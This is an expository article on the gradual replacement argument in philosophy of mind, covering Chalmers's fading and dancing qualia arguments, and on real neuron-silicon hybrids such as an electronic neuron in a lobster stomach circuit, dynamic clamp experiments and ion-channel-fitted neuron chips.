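# Neuron-silicon hybrid systems and the gradual replacement argument

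## The gradual replacement argument and what a real case must satisfy

The gradual replacement argument is a thought experiment about whether consciousness depends on what a brain is made of or only on how its parts work together. In the usual version, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job, until the whole brain is silicon. The person talks and behaves as before at every stage. Anyone who thinks a silicon brain could not be conscious must then explain when and how consciousness disappeared, and defenders of the argument hold that no such explanation is believable.

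Philosophers have debated the case since around 1980, mostly treating the surgery as science fiction, but parts of it now exist. Researchers have wired electronic neurons into living circuits, surgeons fit implants that substitute for damaged tissue, and several groups have connected neurons grown in a dish to computers. How much we can learn about consciousness from these neuron-silicon hybrids depends on the exact form of the argument, in which philosophers can stipulate several things that engineers have to build.

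### How a neuron works

A neuron is a cell that maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. At rest, the inside is roughly 70 millivolts below the outside. The membrane contains ion channels, protein pores that let through charged atoms such as sodium and potassium. Many of these channels open or close according to the voltage. When incoming signals raise the voltage past a threshold, sodium flows in and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond, until potassium flows out and brings it back down. This jump is called an action potential, or spike. It travels along the cell's output fibre, the axon, to synapses, which are junctions with other cells. At most synapses, the spike triggers the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which binds to receptors on the next cell and opens channels there, slightly raising or lowering that cell's voltage. A single neuron may combine thousands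 of such inputs.

### The early versions

Pylyshyn (1980) described the replacement of neurons by chips in *The 'causal power' of machines*, a short commentary on an article by the philosopher John Searle. Searle had argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, and that minds depend on the particular causal powers of brains. Pylyshyn asked what this would mean for a speaker whose brain cells were gradually replaced by integrated circuits with the same input-output function. On Searle's view, the speaker would probably go on talking as before, but at some point the words would stop meaning anything to the speaker. Pylyshyn found that conclusion astonishing and offered it as a reason to reject the view. He also asked whether the right material would matter at the level of cell assemblies, single neurons, proteins or atoms. The dispute was about meaning and reference. Pylyshyn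 did not ask what the speaker would feel halfway through, which is the central question in later versions of the argument.

In Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981), scientists keep a dying man's brain in a nutrient bath and induce in it the firing patterns of pleasant experiences. An accident splits the brain in two, so they fit each half with a device that delivers the impulses it would have received from the other. They keep dividing the brain until, ten centuries later, every neuron has its own bath and attendant and fires on schedule. When a neuron wears out, the attendant replaces it with another of the same kind. There is no silicon in the story, and replacing worn cells is its least controversial step. The more controversial change is that the neurons lose their causal connection to one another, and each now fires because a programmed cartridge triggers it. The attendants see no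 harm in this, and conclude that one neuron of each type, firing once, would suffice for every possible experience. The story is a useful warning about arguments that proceed by small steps, since each removal looks harmless but the end point is absurd.

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness* (2022), Gidon, Aru and Larkum imagined recording every spike in the brain of a participant who presses a button on seeing a green light, and then forcing each neuron to replay its own recording. The participant presses the button again, although no neuron is driving any other. Gidon and colleagues point out that the replay keeps the biology but removes the cause-and-effect relations between neurons, the reverse of Pylyshyn's thought experiment.

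### Organizational invariance

The version most philosophers now discuss comes from Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the ache of a headache. Chalmers defends a principle of organizational invariance, according to which systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same kind of experience, whatever they are made of.

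Functional organization has an exact meaning here. To specify one, a theorist lists a number of components, a set of possible states for each component, and the rules by which states depend on earlier states and on inputs. For a system with *n* components the rule for component *i* has the form

sᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), x(t)),

where s stands for a component's state and x for the input from outside, with a further rule that fixes the system's outputs. The rules leave open what the components are. Two systems that realize the same rules, and are in corresponding states at the time in question, are functional isomorphs. Chalmers adds the clause about corresponding states because a sleeping twin might share a waking person's organization without sharing the experience. The grain must be fine enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks that the level of individual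 neurons probably suffices for a brain, though a coarser level might work too.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers argues by reductio, assuming the opposite of what he wants to establish and drawing out the consequences. *Fading qualia and dancing qualia* (Speaks, 2018) reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that if absent qualia are possible, then fading qualia are possible. The second is that fading qualia are not possible.

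1. Suppose that a functional isomorph of a conscious person could lack experience altogether, because silicon is the wrong material. Chalmers calls this isomorph Robot.
2. A replacement series runs from the person to Robot. Each system differs from the last by one small part, and all of them are functional isomorphs of the person.
3. The person has vivid experience and Robot has none. So either experience vanishes abruptly between two neighbouring systems, or it fades over the series.
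4. Abrupt disappearance is not credible.
5. Fading is not credible either, because it would produce a conscious and rational being who is wrong about nearly everything in their own experience.
6. So the supposition was false, and Robot is conscious.

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the possible outcomes the same way, into sudden loss, gradual fading and persistence. Shanahan argues that the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch are committed to gradual fading, because their integrated information theory denies consciousness to ordinary digital simulations of a brain.

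Chalmers objects that experience could disappear abruptly only if the laws of nature contained a kind of discontinuity unknown anywhere else. Any particular threshold, such as 25 or 50 percent silicon, would be arbitrary, and the replacement steps could be made so small that exchanging a few molecules would eliminate a whole field of experience. Some physical systems do respond sharply to tiny changes, but the dependence is still continuous, so there are intermediate values. If experience had intermediate values, it would fade rather than disappear abruptly. Chalmers also finds it bizarre that swapping a single neuron back and forth could make experience blink on and off. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, gives this last point less weight because some researchers take seriously the hypothesis that ordinary experience comes in discrete frames with unnoticed gaps.

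The case against fading depends on Joe, a hypothetical person halfway along the series. The original person is at a basketball game and sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears a roaring crowd and has a throbbing headache. Joe sees tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a twinge. Yet Joe is a functional isomorph of the original person, so he exclaims about the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. If judgement is a matter of functional organization, he also judges that his experience is vivid. Searle had imagined a patient who notices the loss while his voice keeps speaking outside his control. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could hold the new belief, since the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before.

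Chalmers bases this argument on what the middle of the replacement series would be like. He allows that experience might dwindle along the series, and that a single replacement might take a system from the faintest experience to none. The argument is easily mistaken for a weaker one, which Chalmers denies making. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), for example, presents it as an induction in which one replacement makes no difference to consciousness, so neither does the next, and so on to the end. That induction resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

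So the argument depends mostly on the claim about rational subjects. Chalmers holds that a conscious being who reasons properly and is paying attention can form roughly accurate judgements about what they experience. He offers this as an empirical regularity. People who are falling asleep have fading experience, but their functioning declines with it, and they do not believe they are wide awake. The claim allows for people who are badly wrong about their own experience, such as some patients with brain damage who deny that they are blind. Chalmers sets them aside because their capacity to form beliefs is impaired.

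The regularity is based only on familiar cases, in which experience and functioning changed together. Nobody has yet observed a case in which the material changed while the functioning stayed the same. Mogensen reports that the philosopher Ned Block also disputes that Joe is working properly, since the processes Joe uses to inspect his experience are misfiring completely. Replying that Joe cannot be malfunctioning because he is a functional isomorph assumes that only functional organization counts, which is the point at issue. Mogensen accepts this objection but suspects that the argument can be repaired, because something about Joe remains bizarre however he is described. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, is more critical and asks why anyone should trust introspective reports in this situation at all.

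### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument works, it shows only that Robot has some experience. Robot might still see blue where the original person sees red. The people between them in the series need not be like Joe, because their experience could be rich and differ only in hue. So Chalmers needs another argument to show that the experience stays the same.

He again begins by supposing the opposite, that a person and a silicon isomorph see red and blue respectively when they look at the same apple. He divides the series between them into ten stretches, each replacing a tenth of the brain. Red and blue differ too much for ten unnoticeable changes to add up to that difference, so at least one stretch must contain a change big enough to notice. The two systems at the ends of that stretch differ physically in one circuit, which is made of neurons in one and silicon in the other, and they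 differ noticeably in experience.

Chalmers then imagines installing a copy of the silicon circuit as a backup in the head of the person with the living one. Sensors, which he calls transducers, give the copy the same input as the living circuit, so its internal state keeps pace. Effectors let it act on the rest of the brain, and a switch determines which of the two circuits does so. When the living circuit is in control, the person sees red. When the silicon circuit is in control, the person is physically just like the other system apart from an idle piece of tissue, and so must see blue. Flipping the switch repeatedly would make the person's experience alternate between red and blue. Yet the person's functional organization is the same as if nobody had touched the switch, so the person shows no surprise, says nothing about the change and forms no new judgement. Chalmers finds it entirely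 implausible that an attentive, rational subject could miss such a change. The same reasoning applies to absent qualia, with experience going from vivid to faint and back.

Chalmers adds a sceptical worry for anyone who accepts dancing qualia. The molecules in a living brain change constantly while the functional roles of its parts stay steady. If experience depended on these molecular details, everybody's qualia might be dancing all the time.

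Chalmers acknowledges gaps in the argument. It does not exclude very slight inversions, such as one between two dark reds separated by steps too small to see, or inversions in the unattended fringe of vision. It also does not apply directly to an isomorph that runs much faster or slower than a brain, because its circuits could not work alongside neurons. The same is true of the idea that experience depends on a system's distant past. He considers all these possibilities unattractive.

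Other critics think the gap is larger. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, compares the switch to one that alternates between real planets in motion and a computer simulation of them. The two share an abstract causal structure, but only the real planets move. An observer can see that difference, whereas only the subject could detect a difference in feeling, and the subject's behaviour is the same by hypothesis. Harnad concludes that Chalmers assumes what he set out to show. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that the same reasoning equivocates. Chalmers called dancing qualia the more powerful of his two arguments in 1995, but according to Mogensen he now ranks fading qualia higher.

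Chalmers also considered performing the switch experiment on himself, but wrote that there was no point because "we know what the result will be." Because the circuits match, he would report a constant red whether or not his experience changed.

### What the conclusion covers

The conclusion applies only to functional isomorphs, including strange ones. If a large population of people, organized by radio, realized the organization of a brain, Chalmers would accept that the whole had experiences. But the principle does not cover a machine that produces similar behaviour by a different internal process, or a device that copies a brain only roughly. It also does not specify which kinds of organization give rise to experience.

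Chalmers holds that the argument's conclusion is a law of nature. He grants that an unconscious isomorph is conceivable and perhaps possible in some broad sense, as a world with different physics is, but he denies that one could exist under the laws of the actual world. He calls the resulting view nonreductive functionalism. It says that organization fixes experience but that the two need not be the same thing, so a dualist about the mind could accept it.

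The argument also assumes that each chip can perfectly reproduce the local function of the neuron it replaces. Chalmers equips the first chip with transducers that convert electrical signals and chemical ions into digital form, and with effectors that convert the result back into electrical and chemical output. He says the replacement leaves the brain's organization unchanged as long as the chip's input-output function is right. If no chip could do this, there would be no silicon isomorph, but the principle would survive because it holds only that *if* a system is an isomorph, it has the same experience. Mogensen stresses the same conditional form. The principle would then not apply to silicon systems. Whether silicon can make an isomorph is an engineering and biological question, and Schwitzgebel, following the philosopher Rosa Cao, doubts that anything but another neuron would do.

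Whether the same *person* survives the replacement is a separate question, often raised alongside this one, and it can be set aside here. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, discusses gradual replacement as one route by which people might leave biology behind, the other being to scan a brain and load the result into a computer. Many people find the gradual route safer. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, object that faster and faster replacement approaches instantaneous replacement, so anyone who trusts only the slow kind must believe that identity fails at some particular speed. The argument from fading and dancing qualia concerns whether there is experience at all, and of what kind, which one can answer without settling who the subject is. Zuboff's attendants separate the two questions when they remark that a brain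 with all new neurons would still have an experiencer, new or old. Chalmers separates them by limiting his switch to about a tenth of the brain, since switching half of it might create a new person who would have no reason to notice a change.

### Six conditions for a real case

Turning the story into an actual procedure would mean satisfying six conditions, each of which corresponds to something Chalmers stipulates.

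| Condition | What it demands | Where the argument relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The artificial part gives the same output as the original for the same input | Every system in the series is a functional isomorph of the first |
| Two-way coupling | The part responds to living tissue and acts on it in return, in real time | Transducers and effectors join each chip to its neighbours |
| Removal | The original part no longer does the work | The series leads to a brain with no neurons |
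| Repetition | The step can follow again and again, over larger areas | A single exchange grows into a whole replaced brain |
| Report | A conscious, rational subject describes their experience | Joe and the person with the switch both judge what they experience |
| Reversal | A switch passes control between the living part and the artificial one | Dancing qualia require changes back and forth in one subject |

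Whether a replacement part matches the original is hard to judge because it depends on which inputs and outputs count. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a framework for classifying objections to digital consciousness, describes critics who think neuroscience has overemphasized spikes. Their complaint could mean that the brain's chemistry itself matters to consciousness, or only that a correct functional description must include more than spikes. Gidon and colleagues list some candidates, including calcium concentrations, transmitter release and activity in glial cells, the non-neuronal cells that support neurons. Chalmers would include glia among the parts to replace if they turned out to matter. The match must also hold for inputs nobody has tried, since functional organization covers what a part *would* do, so a device that reproduces one recording perfectly may still fail.

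The replay experiment shows why coupling needs a separate entry. Every neuron in the participant's brain fires exactly as before, but the neurons no longer affect one another, so the causal organization is lost. A stimulator that delivers well-timed pulses but doesn't respond to the neurons' activity has the same defect on a smaller scale.

The original neurons must be removed because adding an artificial neuron to an intact circuit leaves the original tissue in place to support whatever experience there is. The replacement must be repeated because early cases in the series do little to distinguish the two sides. Chalmers presumes that a brain with only a few chips would have experience much like the original, and an opponent who believes experience fades as neurons are replaced can agree. With repetition, chips must also work with other chips as well as with cells, because once two neighbouring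 neurons are both silicon, Chalmers drops the transducers between them and lets the chips communicate digitally.

The report requirement excludes any preparation without a subject who can describe what they feel, however good its electronics. The reversal and removal requirements can conflict, because there is nothing to switch back to if surgeons destroy the living circuit or disease did so years earlier. Chalmers avoids the conflict by pushing the living connections aside while the tissue keeps receiving its inputs, so that it is out of action but alive and in the right state to take over again.

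## An electronic neuron in a lobster's stomach circuit

In 1999 physicists and biologists at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) disabled a neuron in a circuit from a lobster's stomach and connected an electronic neuron to the remaining cells. An electronic neuron is an analog circuit that reproduces the voltage behaviour of a living one. The result was a working hybrid circuit, in which living and artificial neurons influence each other in real time. The experiment resembles one step of a replacement series, in a circuit so small that biologists can identify every cell.

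### The pyloric circuit

The stomatogastric ganglion of lobsters and crabs is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the movements of the foregut. Fourteen of them form the pyloric circuit, which controls the muscles that pump and filter food at the rear of the foregut. The circuit is a central pattern generator, meaning it produces a rhythm for these muscles without needing a rhythmic signal from elsewhere.

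Three of the fourteen cells, one anterior burster neuron (AB) and two pyloric dilator neurons (PD), form a pacemaker group (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004). Electrical synapses join these cells, so current flows directly between them in proportion to the difference in their voltages. The other neurons follow the pacemaker group. They include one lateral pyloric neuron (LP) and, in the spiny lobster, eight pyloric neurons (PY). All of these neurons fire in bursts, which are runs of spikes on top of a slow rise in voltage. Inhibition between the pacemaker group and the followers makes their bursts alternate.

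Researchers who want to replace a neuron need to know what it is connected to, and in this circuit they do. Harris-Warrick reports in *Mechanisms for Neuromodulation of Biological Neural Networks* that biologists can find the same fourteen cells in one animal after another and have mapped all the synapses between them. The cells are also large and easy to record from, according to a laboratory description from Brandeis University, and the ganglion keeps producing its rhythm after removal to a dish. Experimenters can use that rhythm as a simple, though not very demanding, test of whether a replacement works.

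### Dynamic clamp

An artificial neuron has to exchange signals with living cells quickly enough to take part in their activity. Dynamic clamp makes this possible. It reads a living cell's voltage, computes the current that a missing channel, synapse or neighbour would supply, and injects that current in real time. In 1992 Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues, in *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, used the method to connect a computer model of the LP neuron to a living PD neuron. In the natural circuit these two cells inhibit each other. The model ran on a signal-processing board in a Macintosh computer, which repeated the following loop every 0.7 milliseconds:

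1. An electrode in the PD neuron measures its voltage.
2. The processor computes how much inhibition the model LP neuron receives at that voltage.
3. The processor advances the model's equations by one time step, which gives the model neuron a new voltage.
4. From the new voltage, the processor computes how far the artificial synapse onto the PD neuron has opened, and how much current would flow through it.
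5. An amplifier injects that current, typically a few nanoamps, into the PD neuron.

The fourth step has to take account of the receiving cell as well as the sending one. The current through a synapse is

I = g (V_rev − V),

where g is the synapse's conductance at that moment, V is the receiving cell's voltage and V_rev is the voltage at which the current would fall to zero. Suppose that V_rev is −80 millivolts, a usual value for an inhibitory synapse in this work. A cell at −50 millivolts then receives three times as much current as a cell at −70, although the synapse has opened equally far in both cases. In a second set-up, Renaud-LeMasson and colleagues connected the model to a living PY neuron, and the inhibitory effect of successive LP spikes grew during each burst, presumably because the PY neuron's voltage was rising.

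The team adjusted the model until it fired at the same point in the cycle as the living LP neuron, then increased one of the model's currents. The model fired more spikes per burst, which delayed the next burst in the PD neuron and lengthened the whole cycle. The model therefore causally affected the living circuit, but the team had added it alongside the LP neuron, which was still active in the ganglion. Later equipment completed the loop much faster, taking 0.1 milliseconds in *Slow Noise in the Period of a Biological Oscillator Underlies Gradual Trends*.

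### The San Diego replacement

UCSD (1999) announced its experiment in a press release that October. The team had removed crucial neurons from the pyloric circuit, which left the others oscillating abnormally. The network returned to normal when the team added an electronic neuron made from $7.50 worth of Radio Shack parts. "We've created lobster 'epilepsy' and then cured it," said Henry Abarbanel, a project leader. In *Physics and Medicine*, Abarbanel and Selverston (2000) gave a similar account the following spring but mentioned only one damaged neuron. They wrote that the remaining cells oscillated too irregularly for muscles to interpret the signals, and that interaction with the electronic neuron restored the circuit's natural activity. In a talk that June, *Small Networks of Biological and Electronic Neurons*, Abarbanel (2000) called the procedure a "neural transplant".

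The hybrid had three neurons, one electronic and two living, although a reader of these accounts would probably picture thirteen living neurons working with one electronic neuron. Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000) reported the experiment in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*, and several of the same researchers summarized it soon afterwards. According to Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, the electronic neuron stood in for AB in its interaction with an isolated pair of PD neurons. The hybrid therefore reconstructed the pacemaker group without the eleven cells that normally follow it.

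In an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Biological Neurons*, Elson, Selverston and colleagues isolated such a pair. They blocked the chemical synapses onto the PD neurons with the drug picrotoxin and used light to inactivate the other cells electrically connected to them. The two PD neurons kept bursting, but irregularly. Their natural connection synchronized their slow voltage waves but not their individual spikes. When the team silenced one neuron, the other still burst irregularly, so the irregularity came from the cells themselves.

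Connecting another oscillator to two irregular ones can make them regular. Pinto and colleagues observed the same effect in pairs of electronic neurons. Each was irregular alone, but over a range of coupling strengths the two settled into a steady rhythm together. This fits Abarbanel and Selverston's remark that the mutual interaction restored the rhythm.

In a second experiment, Pinto and colleagues connected a more elaborate electronic neuron in both directions to one PD neuron, while AB and the other PD neuron remained alive and attached. Without the connection, the electronic and living cells burst independently. With positive coupling, which works like a natural electrical synapse, their bursts synchronized but their spikes did not. With strong enough negative coupling, which pushes the voltages apart, they burst in alternation. The experiment tested how well the electronic neuron interacted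 with living tissue, but the electronic neuron did not replace any living cell.

UCSD also claimed, wrongly, that artificial and biological neurons had never before functioned together in a network. Renaud-LeMasson and colleagues had connected theirs seven years earlier. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that group's work and report that its digital model replaced an LP, PD or PY neuron in various experiments. They also mention Yarom's *Rhythmogenesis in a hybrid system* (1991), which describes four analog oscillators linked to a neuron in a slice of brain tissue. Yarom described the connection as reciprocal, but Pinto and colleagues say that the living neuron sent nothing back.

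### The equations in the circuit

The San Diego electronic neuron solves a set of equations based on a model by J. L. Hindmarsh and R. M. Rose. The version that Pinto and colleagues built has four variables:

dx/dt = ay + bx² − cx³ − dz + I

dy/dt = e − fx² − y − gw

dz/dt = μ(−z + S(x + h))

dw/dt = ν(−kw + r(y + l))

Here x is the membrane voltage, y is a fast current and z is a slow one. The variable w represents a still slower process, such as the movement of calcium between stores inside the cell and the surrounding fluid. I is a constant input current, and the remaining letters are constants that the team estimated from the relation between current and voltage in the living neurons.

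The neuron bursts because its variables change at different speeds. Together, x and y produce rapid spikes. While the voltage is high, z builds up slowly, because μ is only 0.00215. Since z enters the first equation with a minus sign, it eventually lowers the voltage and ends the burst, then decays until spiking can resume. The variable w changes even more slowly (ν is 0.0009) and varies the length of the bursts. Disconnecting one wire sets g to zero, which removes the influence of w and leaves a three-variable neuron, the kind that replaced AB.

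The hardware consists of integrators, multipliers, adders and inverters built from standard components. The team chose an analog circuit because digital processors of the time were slow to solve equations with such different time scales and would have needed converters to communicate with the cells. An adjustable amplifier reshapes the output to resemble the waveform of whichever living neuron the circuit works with.

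To connect two electronic neurons, Pinto and colleagues used an artificial electrical synapse. It gives one neuron a current of size

I = (G / 470 kΩ) × (x₁ − x₂)

and the other an equal and opposite current. G is the coupling strength, a number between −1 and 1. If G is 0.3 and the voltages differ by 1 volt, the current is 0.3 ÷ 470,000 amps, or about 0.64 microamps. That is more than a hundred times the few nanoamps that Renaud-LeMasson and colleagues injected into living cells. Electronic neurons work with differences of volts and living ones with differences of millivolts, so the signals between them need rescaling. At a strength of 0.3 the two electronic neurons burst regularly and together, though their spikes still did not coincide. At 0.6 the spikes coincided too.

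### Why three or four variables sufficed

Renaud-LeMasson and colleagues used the standard approach, which describes each type of ion channel separately, and needed 10 to 15 equations to represent an LP neuron and its synapses. The San Diego team began with recordings of isolated neurons and estimated how many independent quantities were needed to generate those voltage patterns. The number was usually between three and five, according to Pinto and colleagues. The living cell has far more components, but in normal operation they do not vary independently, so a few combined quantities are enough to describe the voltage.

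This is good news for anyone who hopes to build replacement neurons, since a part can apparently take a neuron's place in a rhythm without copying its chemistry. But the match covers only the voltage at the cell body under the conditions of the team's recordings, and a functional isomorph has to match under other conditions too.

It is also hard to define a match between an electronic neuron and a living one. Both the three-variable and four-variable neurons are chaotic, so two copies that start in almost the same state soon drift apart. Their components also have a tolerance of about 5 percent. Even two electronic neurons of the same design will therefore not produce the same spikes for long, and living neurons of the same type also differ from one another. Researchers have to compare general features instead, such as whether bursts synchronize. A defender of the replacement argument could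 accept this and require only that the artificial part behave as the original *might* have behaved, but that is a weaker requirement than giving the same output for the same input.

The electronic neurons reproduced the general features of living ones fairly well. Pinto and colleagues varied the coupling between two electronic neurons and compared the results with those of Elson and colleagues for two living PD neurons. Both pairs switched abruptly from bursting together to bursting in alternation as the coupling went from positive to negative, and Pinto and colleagues call the agreement excellent, though only qualitative. The one difference was that with negative coupling the living neurons became more regular, almost periodic, whereas the electronic ones remained mostly chaotic. The data from living neurons were also much sparser, and there were hardly any for chemical synapses.

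The largest omission is probably the neuromodulators that the ganglion's cells receive besides fast signals from their neighbours. These substances change how neurons behave over seconds or minutes. Harris-Warrick reports that more than 100 fibres from other ganglia enter this cluster of 30 neurons, and that researchers had already identified twelve transmitters in them. Dopamine made the AB neuron burst, silenced two other types of pyloric neuron and caused the rest to fire steadily. Since AB is the main pacemaker, its response to each substance largely determines the speed of the rhythm.

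An electronic AB with no chemical sensors cannot respond to dopamine. An experimenter can imitate the effect by turning up the input current or changing a time constant, but then the experimenter is performing part of the neuron's function. Before their second experiment, Pinto and colleagues cut the nerve that carries activating inputs to the ganglion, so this deficiency could not appear in that experiment.

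The electronic neuron also doesn't reproduce a living neuron's shape. Elson and colleagues explain that a PD neuron generates its spikes in the axon and its slow waves in fine branches some distance away, where its natural electrical synapses are also located. The electronic neuron reproduces only the voltage that reaches the cell body, and its current also enters at the cell body.

This adjustment takes time, and the tissue survives for only a limited period. In *Automatic calibration for hybrid circuits of living and artificial neurons*, Reyes-Sánchez, Elices and colleagues (2017) identify matching the scales of voltage and time as a main obstacle to building hybrid circuits and set out to automate the scaling.

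### A stricter test in the leech

Experiments on the medicinal leech give better evidence of how closely an artificial neuron matches a living one, because researchers altered both in the same way and compared the effects. Pairs of neurons that inhibit each other help to time the leech's heartbeat. In *Using a hybrid neural system to reveal regulation of neuronal network activity*, Sorensen, Cymbalyuk and Calabrese (2004) connected one living heart neuron to a silicon model of its partner. According to *Blue plaque review series* (Calabrese and Marder, 2026), the team blocked the living cell's natural synaptic input with a drug, and at first both neurons fired continuously. They began to burst in alternation as soon as the team used dynamic clamp to switch on the artificial synapses.

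The alternation depends on two currents. In the silent neuron, inhibition gradually activates an inward current called I_h, which pushes its voltage back up. The active neuron fires more and more slowly as a calcium current wears off. Eventually the silent neuron escapes from inhibition, starts to fire and silences its partner. The living cell had both currents naturally, and the silicon neuron had versions based on measurements from living heart neurons.

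Sorensen and colleagues then changed I_h in each neuron. The amount and speed of the current determined how long a neuron stayed silent, and therefore the period of the rhythm. Changes in the silicon neuron accurately mimicked similar changes in the living one, and the team concluded that the model was an effective replacement. The experiment went beyond reproducing a single recording by showing that the two neurons respond alike when conditions change, but it varied only one current in a two-neuron circuit.

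### Slow changes in the living part

Living neurons also adjust to an artificial neuron added to their circuit. In *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, Prinz and Marder used dynamic clamp to add an extra model neuron to the lobster's pyloric circuit. The model fired continuously on its own, but it fired in bursts when mutual inhibition linked it to a rhythmically active cell. With suitable synapses, it slowed the whole rhythm. Over the following hours, the living part of the circuit sped up, partly or fully offsetting the slowdown. This change reversed after the researchers disconnected the model.

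Thoby-Brisson and Simmers (2000) observed an even slower adjustment. When they cut the nerve that supplies the lobster's pyloric network with neuromodulators, the network fell silent. After three or four days in culture, it resumed a similar rhythm without them.

These findings make it harder to say when a replacement matches the original neuron. If a neuron changes its behaviour in response to several hours of past activity, a complete description of its function has to include the rules for that change. The constants in the San Diego circuit stay where the experimenter sets them. Pinto and colleagues also compared their pairs of electronic neurons in 20-second recordings, which were too short to reveal a slow drift. The remaining cells might even adapt to a faulty replacement until the rhythm looked normal, which would hide the poor match.

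However, Prinz and Marder chose a model neuron that would disturb the circuit, so their result does not show that the living cells would react the same way to a well-matched replacement. If the replacement were perfect, the cells would have nothing to adapt to.

### The six conditions

The San Diego replacement clearly satisfies two-way coupling, because the electronic neuron and the living cells influenced each other and the rhythm depended on that exchange. It also satisfies removal, but only for one cell, AB, which no longer contributed anything. It only partly satisfies match. The electronic neuron restored a regular rhythm and behaved much like a living cell when coupled to another, but it ignored neuromodulators and could not adapt.

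The experiments largely lack repeated replacements. UCSD announced in 1999 that the next step was to replace the neurons gradually, one after another. A full series for the pacemaker group would need only four systems, containing zero, one, two and three electronic neurons. *A network of electronic neural oscillators reproduces the dynamics* compared a network of three electronic neurons with the living circuit and reports realistic synchronized bursting. That network is a version of the last system, but the researchers built it separately rather than by successive replacements.

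The ganglion sits in a dish and cannot report any experience, and even in a living lobster it controls digestion. If engineers replaced all fourteen cells perfectly, the result would show that silicon can run a pyloric rhythm, but it would not support either side of the argument about consciousness.

Replacement is only partly reversible. Experimenters can connect and disconnect an electronic neuron at will, but a cell destroyed to make room for it cannot take over again. In the experiments that spared the living cell, that cell kept working throughout, so the switch only added or removed an extra neuron. Elson and colleagues silenced one PD neuron without killing it by injecting current to hold its voltage at −80 millivolts. An experimenter could silence AB in the same way and later release it. But a silenced cell still draws some current from its neighbours, and unlike the idle circuit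 in Chalmers's thought experiment, it does not keep updating its state in response to its inputs.

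## Artificial neurons fitted to mammalian cells

The electronic neuron in the lobster experiment reproduced a cell's voltage using three or four equations that did not represent individual ion channels. In *Optimal solid state neurons*, Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019) modelled each type of channel separately and designed a chip to implement the resulting equations. They wanted the chip to respond to any injected current just as a particular mammalian neuron does, so that doctors might one day use it to repair diseased neural circuits. One of the two cell types they studied helps link breathing to heart rhythm, a link that weakens with age and in heart failure.

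### Estimating ion channels from a recording

The work builds on the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the standard description of how ion channels produce a spike. In its simplest form, the membrane voltage V obeys

C dV/dt = g_Na m³h (E_Na − V) + g_K n⁴ (E_K − V) + g_L (E_L − V) + J

where C is the membrane's capacitance and J is the injected current. The other three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. In each, g is the maximum conductance and E is the voltage at which the current would stop. The letters m, h and n stand for gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that represent how far the channels are open. A rise in voltage quickly opens the sodium channels by increasing m. More slowly, it closes them again by reducing h, and opens the potassium channels by increasing n.

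An electrode can measure V but not the gates, and the constants differ between types of neuron. To estimate the constants, Abu-Hassan and colleagues recorded from neurons in living slices of rat brain. They used pyramidal neurons from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and brain-stem neurons that fire as the animal breathes in. Drugs blocked signals from other cells, so each neuron's only input was the current the experimenters injected into its cell body.

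Each neuron received 60 ten-second current patterns that combined steps of different lengths and heights with chaotic oscillations. Steps of different lengths reveal channels that recover at different speeds, while steps of different heights push the cell above and below its firing threshold. The chaotic oscillations make the neuron's state depend less on what happened earlier, which makes the fitting easier.

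The team then used data assimilation, a method that adjusts a model until it follows a set of observations. The computer searched for the constants that minimized

(1/2N) Σ { [V(tᵢ) − x₁(tᵢ)]² + u(tᵢ)² }

Here V(tᵢ) is the recorded voltage at time tᵢ, x₁(tᵢ) is the model's voltage, and N is the number of time points. The term u is a temporary correction that pulls the model towards the recording during the search. Because u adds to the total, the search favours constants that work without it. The model usually predicts new recordings well if u has almost vanished by the end of the search, but the predictions fail if it hasn't. For the hippocampal neuron, the search used 940 milliseconds of recording in steps of 0.02 milliseconds, or 47,000 points. This method estimates all the constants from a single voltage trace, whereas some earlier methods used drugs to isolate the channels and measured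 them one at a time.

### From equations to a chip

The chip has a small analog circuit for each type of channel. Within it, each gate circuit makes a delayed copy of the membrane voltage, V_γ, and converts it into a current

I = (I_max / 2) × [1 + tanh β(V_γ − V_t)]

This is an S-shaped curve. The current is close to zero when V_γ is far below the threshold V_t, reaches half its maximum at the threshold and levels off above it. The constant β sets the steepness. For sodium, the circuit subtracts the current of the closing gate from that of the opening gate.

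Conventional silicon designs fix the steepness β, but in living neurons it varies between channels. Abu-Hassan and colleagues therefore designed a circuit that adds several S-shaped curves with different thresholds. The sum of nine curves closely reproduced the measured curve of one potassium channel. The chip works between 0 and 1.8 volts, so the team stretched the biological range of −100 to +45 millivolts to fit. A resting potential of −70 millivolts becomes about 372 millivolts on the chip.

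Earlier designers had fitted Hodgkin–Huxley equations to a neuron and hoped the constants would also work in their hardware. Abu-Hassan and colleagues derived their equations from the circuit itself, so they could use the fitted constants directly as the chip's settings. They tested the fitting method on a simpler, three-channel chip whose settings they already knew. From a 600-millisecond recording of the chip's voltage, they recovered the best-constrained settings to within 4 percent.

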